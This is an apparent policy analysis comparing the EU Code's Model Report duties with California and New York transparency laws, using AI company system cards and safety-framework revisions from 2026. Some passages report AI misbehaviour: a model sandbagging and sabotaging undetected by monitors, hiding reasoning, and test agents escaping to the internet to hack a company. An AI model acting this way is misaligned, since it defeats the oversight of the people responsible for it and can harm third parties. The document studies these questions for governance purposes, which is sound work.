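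For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Because the samples are random, the company cannot choose flattering ones. Officials can use them to look for faults that a summary score doesn't show, such as a software error that ended some of the model's attempts early and made it seem less capable. If the error affected half of all attempts, five samples would include at least one faulty attempt 97 percent of the time. If it affected one attempt in ten, the chance would drop to 41 percent. Officials would need 59 samples for a 95 percent chance of catching an error that affected one attempt in twenty, and the Code entitles them to ask for a "sufficiently large number".

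The remaining measures require signatories to provide context. Measure 7.1 requires them to describe the model, its expected uses and the principles they intend it to follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). Measure 7.4 requires them to attach any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why they chose those evaluators, or justify having used none. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change how to manage these risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

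The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim report containing the material required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The company must therefore have its reasons ready at release, but officials might wait up to three weeks for the test results and samples they would need to check them. In either case, the Code does not require the company to wait for a reply, so the AI Office reviews the release but its approval is not required.

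### One release on paper

In the earlier example, the developer's model scored 54 percent against a threshold of 60. Suppose it completed 216 of the test's 400 tasks. If these tasks are a fair sample of the planning work that matters, chance alone could have moved the score by about 4.9 points in either direction, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. When outside specialists retested the company's earlier models, they got scores about 3 points higher than its own staff had. Earlier models also gained about 4 points in the six months after their tests, as users found better ways to work with them.

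The three allowances add up to a safety margin of about 12 points, twice the model's actual margin of six. The worst rarely happens in all three respects at once, so the allowances could instead be combined as independent errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives 7 points, which is still more than the model has. Simple addition is also better for two of the allowances, because the outside testers always found higher scores and later models always improved. Those two alone bring the expected score to 61. A company that allowed only for chance would need a margin of 4.9 points and could call the model safely below the threshold.

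This developer counts all three and treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. It adds a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those related to biological weapons. The developer's framework accepts a classifier if skilled testers can get past it in no more than 1 percent of attempts. The testers succeed in 3 of 1,000 attempts, a measured rate of 0.3 percent. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent, which is still within the limit, so the classifier passes.

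But attackers can try more than once. Suppose the company suspends an account after ten attempts, and each attempt has a 0.3 percent chance of success, independently of the others. One account gives an attacker about a 3 percent chance of at least one success, while 20 accounts allow 200 attempts and raise the chance to about 45 percent. The decision depends on how hard it is to open 20 accounts and how much harm someone could do with one answer.

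In California or New York, the developer could cover the four required summaries in a paragraph:

> We tested the model on 400 planning tasks relevant to biological weapons. It completed 54 percent, below our threshold of 60 percent. As a precaution, we added a classifier, which testers bypassed in 3 of 1,000 attempts. An outside laboratory repeated part of the test. Our safety committee reviewed these results before deployment, as our framework requires.

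The Model Report would have to go further. The table gives the core of what the developer might write for the AI Office.

| Requirement | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Justification and safety margin (7.2) | We added 12 points to the score and therefore treat the model as above our threshold. We accept the remaining risk because the classifier stops over 99 percent of attempts, we suspend accounts after ten attempts, and our identity checks make it hard to open many accounts. |
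| Conditions under which the justification fails (7.2) | Testers bypass the classifier in more than 1 percent of attempts; somebody publishes a method that works repeatedly; or a thief obtains the model's weights and runs it without the classifier. |
| How the company decided (7.2) | The chief risk officer and the head of research approved the release. The outside laboratory asked for more time, and we extended its test from five days to ten. |
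| Risk with and without safeguards (7.3) | The model completed 54 percent of the tasks with the classifier off and 2 percent with it on. |
| Test evidence (7.3) | Full results, methods and scoring, a comparison with human experts, and five random transcripts from each test. |
| Outside reports (7.4) | The laboratory's report, and our reasons for choosing this laboratory. |
| Wider changes in risk (7.5) | The model's written reasoning is harder to follow than its predecessor's, which makes our monitoring less reliable. |

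An official would know from the Model Report to ask for evidence about the identity checks, but a Californian reading the paragraph would have no reason to think the checks mattered.

### Safety cases

Engineers have a standard form for such reasoning, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. Industries such as aviation and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

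For the invented release, the main claim would be that people cannot use the deployed model to get meaningful help with a biological attack. It would rest on four smaller claims:

- The classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to obtain dangerous help. The evidence is the trial with 1,000 attempts.
- The company stops people who keep trying. The evidence is a test in which its staff tried to open 20 accounts.
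- The few answers that get through are not enough to carry out an attack. The evidence is a trial in which people without biological training worked from a handful of such answers.
- Nobody can run the model without the classifier. The evidence is an outside review of the company's security.

When the argument is set out like this, a critic can see which claim to challenge and how its failure would weaken the argument. If the security review turned out to be poor, the success of the classifier trial would no longer matter much. Readers can also see how doubts accumulate. If the company is 95 percent confident in each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 81 percent confident that all four are true.

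Joshua Clymer and three co-authors adapted the idea to advanced AI in a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases*, which sorts a developer's possible arguments into four types. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI advisor judges it safe. A developer whose model scored 20 percent on the biological tasks could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. At 54 percent, with a margin of 12 points, the developer needs to argue that outside controls would prevent one, which requires far more evidence because the developer has to anticipate what attackers will do.

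The Code never uses the term "safety case", and a signatory could satisfy Measure 7.2 with ordinary prose. But the measure requires similar content: a claim that the risk is acceptable, an argument for that claim and the conditions that would defeat it. An author can write a safety case without looking for contrary evidence, and people who want to release a model may build a well-constructed argument from only the evidence that supports release. The list of defeating conditions, which the company also writes, reduces this problem somewhat.

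### Reasons in the system cards of 2026

The public has to look for a developer's reasons in its system cards. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives the reason for release in one sentence. OpenAI treated the three new models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and had added safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The phrase, which comes from the company's own framework, shows that OpenAI believed it had met its standard. Readers have to judge from the descriptions of tests and safeguards whether they agree.

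OpenAI had more to explain when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places a model at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

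OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the release, gives reasons for releasing Astra. OpenAI had isolated and encrypted the model more strictly, trained it to resist attempts to trick it, and monitored all outside use in which it operates tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the case similarly relies on Astra doing better than a model that OpenAI had already released. Such comparisons only partly support the decision to release Astra. If a model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half.

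OpenAI was open about its uncertainty. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. A signatory would have to cover this last change in its Model Report under Measure 7.5, which gives less readable reasoning as an example of such a change. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

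The seven-point overview does not name anything that would make OpenAI restrict or withdraw Astra. OpenAI could have stated what it would do if Astra evaded its monitors in ordinary use. This was an obvious condition to include, because the monitoring results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them. Measure 7.2 requires the company to state such a condition if it can reasonably foresee it.

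Because these reasons were public, other people could dispute them. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid secret reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, says such claims about what the model cannot do are unjustified, and suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behavior may be a warning sign. The commentator could be wrong, but had a specific inference to dispute. Outsiders can also compare published cards, which nobody outside the AI Office can do with unpublished Model Reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research center in Norway, examined how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's card was alongside four of its earlier ones and others from OpenAI and Google.

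Anthropic's policy asks for a strong argument rather than a particular score, and the company more often expresses its conclusion as an overall level of risk. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its system cards, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the version of this policy adopted in February 2026. The model had reached the top of many concrete tests, so they could no longer settle how dangerous it was. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks were low, but it had to rely on judgment. When test scores no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, a developer has to rely more on its written argument to justify a release.

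Anthropic can support such a judgment by comparing the new model with an earlier one. It had already assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reasoned that the new model was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties related to alignment. The Code permits a similar shortcut for a "similarly safe or safer" model, but on stricter terms. The new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, so being no more capable "overall" would not be enough. The company must also foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.

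Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This is a good example of stating uncertainty because the company named the evidence and changed its conclusion in response. The results of outside testing by METR had also agreed with part of its assessment. But Anthropic still released the models, and the "low" rating alone does not show which rating would have stopped the release.

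Ratings in words are also easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low". Anyone who had read only the summary would have missed the later change in the rating. The Code allows ratings in words too, but a company that uses them in a Model Report must still explain why the ratings justify accepting the risk.

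Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover several models together. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, says the August 2026 edition is organized by type of risk. For each type, it describes the relevant models, their behavior, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. It covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought a month had become a long delay. Anthropic's report also discussed an unreleased model. Mowshowitz suggested several possible reasons for holding it back, including that it was too dangerous or was built for specialized internal work. None of the three legal texts requires a company to publish its reasons for not releasing a model, even one that its own staff use every day.

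The clearest public account of how evidence changed a release came from an outside tester, the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio received access to OpenAI's next flagship on 26 October and found that an early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely refused to help people evade screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November, four days after SecureBio's final report. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the early version's weakness would have mattered mainly if the classifiers had failed. The state laws would require OpenAI to summarize the extent of SecureBio's involvement. The Code would also require it to explain whether and how SecureBio's findings informed the decision to release.

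### The cost of writing it down

The main practical objection to Model Reports is that they take too much work, particularly from the specialists a company can least spare before a release. Frequent releases add to this work. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within about four months, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, reports that the card is more than 200 pages long. Not all of this text is useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skipped the many passages that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but contain nothing unexpected. A Model Report could add more of this material, addressed to officials instead of the public.

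Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the most prominent protest. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta did not base its refusal on the cost of paperwork. The complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis, since the Code expands the few lines of Article 55 into dozens of specific duties. CSET also found that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but regarded this as a strength because most companies had not defined how much risk they would accept.

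The direct cost of writing a Model Report is probably modest for a company of Meta's size. If ten specialists, each costing the company $500,000 a year, spent six full weeks on one, the total would be about $580,000. If the work held up a release expected to bring in $50 million a week, one week's delay would cost more than eighty times as much. Delay is therefore the more serious form of the objection, and the interim report addresses it by letting a company release its model on time with the justification complete and the supporting evidence to follow.

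Under the Code, a signatory can also avoid repetition by referring to information it has already given the AI Office, reusing earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and covering several models in one report if it cannot explain its handling of one without the others. A signatory does not have to hire outside evaluators for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

Much of the expense also arises before anyone starts writing. A developer has to run the tests and build the safeguards to make a responsible decision at all, and has to summarize them for California anyway. The Code mainly adds the argument connecting this evidence to the decision. If a company finds that argument very expensive to produce, it may not have worked it out before deciding, in which case the expense is a reason to have the duty. However, the Code also adds expense by requiring evidence in a particular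 form and some tests that a company might reasonably consider unnecessary for its model.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still explain their decisions, because Article 55 applies to them too. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigor officials will want from companies that choose another way to comply. Meta, which refused to sign, can choose how to show that it complies, but it may have to provide more evidence than if it had signed.

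## Explaining changes and departures from the framework

Developers write their own frameworks and can change them. If the developer in the example raises its capability threshold from 60 to 70 percent, it can release its next model with ordinary safeguards even if the model scores 63 percent. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

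### How much the state duty catches

Neither the California statute nor the New York one defines "material". A court might borrow from American securities law, which treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under a similar test, a ten-point rise in a threshold for biological weapons would surely count, but a two-point rise might not. Neither statute settles whether five two-point rises in a row count as one change.

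A developer can also change its practice without modifying its framework. For example, if the framework promises outside testing "as appropriate", the developer can cut the test from ten days to one. Vague wording therefore protects the developer, because a vague framework is hard to violate and seldom needs changing.

The 30 days allowed for publication leave another gap. Suppose the developer adopts the 70 percent threshold on 1 March, releases its 63 percent model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For four weeks, its website shows a rule that the release broke. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow its published framework, and the company would answer that the statute gives it a month to publish a new one. Anthropic avoids this problem by promising in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

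The statutes also don't specify what the justification must contain. A developer might write, "We raised the threshold to reflect our improved understanding of the risk," which gives a reason but doesn't tell readers what the company learned, whether the new rule is looser, or what finding would make the company restore the old one. New York's supervising office can adopt rules to implement the state's act, so it could require those details and a marked-up copy of the framework. Both states also require a yearly review of the framework, but a developer that makes no changes doesn't have to publish anything.

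### Changelogs, lapses and revised reports under the Code

The EU Code has no materiality test for updates. Under Measure 1.3, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, every update needs a changelog entry describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Five two-point increases in a threshold would require five entries. The explanation in a changelog can be brief, but the signatory must still justify its acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1. A company that changes its threshold to 70 percent must therefore justify both the new threshold and the change to the AI Office.

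Signatories must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it or their adherence to it. Such grounds could include a near miss or a safeguard that has stopped working well. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months. It must also list each time the company failed to follow the framework, give the reasons, and include a plan to fix whatever might cause further failures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on both the Code and SB 53, puts these assessments and the changelog in one closing chapter.

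California and New York do not require developers to list their departures from the framework. A departure is itself a violation there, so a developer has good reason not to disclose one voluntarily. The Code also does not expressly require signatories to send their assessments to the AI Office, so officials may have to request them.

A voluntary example from before these laws suggests what such a list might contain. On its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) still carries an October 2024 review that found four lapses under the first version of the policy:

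- The company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for.

The review is candid about four lapses, all of which Anthropic judged to pose minimal risk to the safety of its models. Anthropic changed the policy in response to three of them. It extended the missed three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests, and it dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet measure one reliably. For the weak testing techniques, it changed its practice instead, by tracking the gaps. Its reasons for the longer interval and the dropped buffer are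 plausible. But a company under a duty to explain departures could follow the same pattern simply because it prefers easier rules.

Measure 7.6 of the Code also requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The developer in the example had named a published method of bypassing its classifier as a condition that would defeat its case. If somebody posts such a method ten weeks after release, the developer must repeat the full assessment and update the report within a reasonable time. If the developer itself plans to change the model in a way that undermines the case, it must finish both before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior haven't changed, a more capable model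 is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

The state laws would not require a new transparency report after the bypass was published, because the model itself would not have changed. The summary available to Californians could therefore still describe a main safeguard that no longer worked.

### Four revisions and the reasons for them

The table compares four changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 and 2026. None of them clearly fell under a legal duty to justify the change.

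| Revision | Earlier rule | New rule | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards rates "medium" or lower; track persuasion as a severe risk | Deploy a High model if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk; stop tracking persuasion | None of the three texts applied |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, May 2025 | Protect model weights against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | None of the three texts applied |
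| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Keep existing safeguards; recommend stronger ones to the whole industry | SB 53 and EU duties, but perhaps not for this document |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Treat a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold | Do not count AI's contribution if overall progress is steady or slowing | As for version 3.0 |

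OpenAI explained that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. It openly acknowledged the change but gave no evidence that the risk had shrunk, and it did not say what would lead it to return persuasion to the framework. Three months later, the Code restored much of that coverage by listing harmful manipulation among its four specified risks, so OpenAI's later framework for regulators had to cover it.

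In 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its changelog stated exactly which insiders it had newly excluded from the standard. The company argued that people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that relatively few employees were capable of a theft. It offered no new evidence for these arguments about the threat and named no finding that would reverse the change. The premise about employees can go out of date, because a larger staff may include more people able to steal a model. In July 2026, Anthropic cited its own growth as a reason to restrict sensitive information internally. A rule for reversing the exclusion could have specified when to reconsider it.

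The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), the same month it narrowed them. Anthropic called the change, an amended footnote, minor. It might still count as material under a statute, since amending a footnote can change whom the company has to defend against.

#### The end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 made the largest change. The 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Later versions kept a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. Version 3.0 removed that language and moved the more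 demanding safeguards into Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited evidence from two and a half years of using the policy. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. Anthropic cited a RAND report for the claim that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible", and pointed to a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety rules.

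This is a serious justification that cites evidence, some of it unflattering to Anthropic. It is less direct about what the company gave up. In the announcement, Anthropic refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" but does not mention a pause. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a separate post that the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund also found that the new version had dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. SB 53 covers all of these, so Anthropic's separate legal framework has to address them even though the company's main policy no longer does.

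Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company had already designated a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for that law, so California law did not require it to justify the revision unless a court held that the policy was also a statutory framework. Anthropic still published its reasons the same day. If the duty had applied, the announcement would probably have met it, although the attorney general could have asked the company why it had not explained some of the deletions.

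#### A threshold that moved three times

Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for automated research was the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold and kept a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

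The company revised the higher threshold in April and again in July. In April it specified that the pace of progress in AI capabilities had to double, not just researchers' productivity. It described the edits as mostly clarifying, though in its changelog it also acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. A company deciding whether a modification is material must likewise choose whether to call it a clarification or a substantive change.

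Suppose AI capabilities have been advancing by 10 units a year and still are, but would now advance by only 4 without AI tools because other sources of progress are running out. The tools have made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the trend hasn't accelerated. In the July change, Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and a steady trend might simply continue. It explained that the question had come up in discussion, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic explained clearly which cases no longer count, but it relied on a conceptual argument and did not say what would lead it to change the definition back.

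Although Anthropic kept redefining the threshold, it did admit to crossing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing concerns the company's research as a whole, while the earlier assessment concerns a single model.

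The admission fits an argument that Williams and Freund attribute to Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Milder consequences made it easier to be honest. That is some evidence in favor of the rewrite, but a threshold with milder consequences also does less to restrain the company.

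### Relaxing safeguards when competitors do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the wider exception in the second version, from 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in its April 2025 revision. To relax a requirement, OpenAI would have to confirm that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

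Such clauses rest on marginal risk, the amount that one company's model adds to the existing danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Attackers who have that model gain little from another, so a second unprotected model might raise the chance only to 1.1 percent. The second company can truthfully report that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points. But once both models are out, the rival can make the same argument about its own. Neither company has a reason to restore its safeguards alone, even though restoring both would remove nearly all of the risk.

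Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic begins with more modest safeguards and promises to raise them in certain circumstances, whereas previously it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others lagged. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. Of anything in the four revisions, these promises come closest to stating what would reverse the change. They are hard to trigger because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The second promise also wouldn't apply if even one relevant competitor had weak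 safeguards.

If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the policy requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

The legal texts leave less room for this reasoning than the companies' policies do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not count harm from information as a catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible in a similar form, but the source must be "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot discount a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This restriction affects what counts as a risk, but the developer still chooses its own safeguards. A signatory to the Code may proceed only if the risks from its own model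 are acceptable, and the Code has no express exception for cases where a competitor is careless. A signatory could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, but it would then have to justify to the AI Office how the risk stays acceptable.

If the problem really is collective, a company that relaxes its rules for this reason should want a law that binds its rivals. Williams and Freund made this point after the February rewrite and thought Anthropic's advocacy fell short of what that reasoning required. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined possible legislation that would include audits and limits on the speed of self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

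### Whether revision should be easy

The early frameworks were guesses, written when language models were essentially chat interfaces. Anthropic had almost no experience to draw on when it chose the test intervals and safety buffers in its first policy in 2023. Holding the company to those numbers would have meant more rushed tests and a buffer that nobody could measure. Williams and Freund argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too soon, and that openly dropping a promise is better than leaving one in place that the company won't follow. Heavy burdens on revision would also discourage improvements such as Anthropic's April 2026 change, which gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Companies that expect trouble whenever they change a precise rule will also write vaguer rules.

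But a rule doesn't constrain a company that can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic lengthened a test interval after missing it, narrowed a security standard in the month it took effect, and dropped a research threshold two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard the February rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If that view spreads, companies will get less credit for making promises and have less reason to keep them.

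Timing alone doesn't show which account is right, because a company usually discovers that a rule is badly designed when it first has to apply it, which is also when the rule first becomes a burden. The stated reasons can help if they include evidence that would have been persuasive even if the old rule had been no burden. The evidence about ambiguous biology tests meets that standard fairly well, but the argument about competitors meets it less well because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

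Outsiders also need to see the old text. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a useful model, since it preserves the original wording and deadline of each safety goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers can check whether a favorable result came from a safer model or an easier rule. Neither state requires a company to keep superseded versions of its framework online. None of the three texts makes a company wait before using a looser rule, for instance by applying it only to models that the company has not yet tested. Such a delay would let developers correct bad rules but remove the temptation to change a rule just to release a particular model.

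A company can still be cautious without a rule. On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing the pause language, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model so that researchers could develop new protections. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend it if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This delay can end when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas under the old policy outsiders could have asked whether the safeguards met the standard for resuming training.

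## Records that a later reviewer could use

A framework or system card shows what a company was willing to publish, usually after internal debate had ended. An investigator who wants to know how the company reached its decision needs other documents, and the state laws and the EU Code each require a few. State agencies receive confidential summaries about internal use, developers keep the original text of anything they redact, and signatories of the Code keep files for the AI Office.

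### Summaries of risk from internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Internal use can cause harm before any release. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July test in which OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to measure its agents' hacking skills. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

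A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing. In New York, the supervising office has to agree to a different schedule. A developer that preferred to report once a year would therefore need New York's consent but could just notify California, which would have to argue that a year was unreasonable if it objected. Even a quarterly summary may reach officials after a model like Mythos Preview has been released outside the company.

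Neither statute specifies what a summary must contain. A developer might write, "We assessed the internal use of our models this quarter and found the risk to be low." Delaney and colleagues propose a much fuller report that addresses means, motive and opportunity separately for misbehaving models and malicious employees. If staff at the company in the example can use a version of the model that never refuses requests, its 54 percent score is evidence about a malicious employee's means, while access limits and monitoring affect the employee's opportunity. The report would also present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion, explain any missing evidence, and include a technical annex with the prompts and scoring rules needed to reproduce the tests.

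Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would have developers start by disclosing four items, including the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 80 to 30 percent over three quarters, officials would see human oversight shrinking even if the developer rated the risk as low in every summary. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify such figures without access to the models, but argue that a written record helps regulators if the developer's claims later prove wrong.

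According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries of those assessments confidential. Developers now submit the summaries through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the state's public-records law does not apply. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

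Officials can share the summaries more easily in New York than in California. New York's supervising office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan proposes that the office share safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. California's statute, in AGORA's copy, expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear how easily California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could obtain one from the agency that holds it.

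New York's confidentiality rule may also contain a drafting error. The rewritten act (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts summaries of internal-use risk from public request if they are sent "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California put this duty and the framework duties in one section, and New York apparently split them without correcting the reference. A journalist could argue that the summaries are open to public request. The state would answer that the legislature plainly meant to protect them, and would probably win.

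### Redactions, omissions and lost test records

Both states let a developer redact its published framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it withheld, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No official has to approve the redaction first.

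If the developer blacks out the name of its biological test and writes that it did so to protect public safety, readers know that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask for the original. But a transparency report only has to contain summaries. If the developer never mentions that an outside laboratory scored the model three points higher, it has redacted nothing, so this rule does not require it to explain the omission or keep the laboratory's figure. A company with an awkward result is therefore safer omitting it than blacking it out, provided the omission does not make the report misleading.

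Neither law gives officials an express right to inspect the unredacted text, so an attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or sue. The 2025 version of RAISE would have let New York's attorney general see the safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it.

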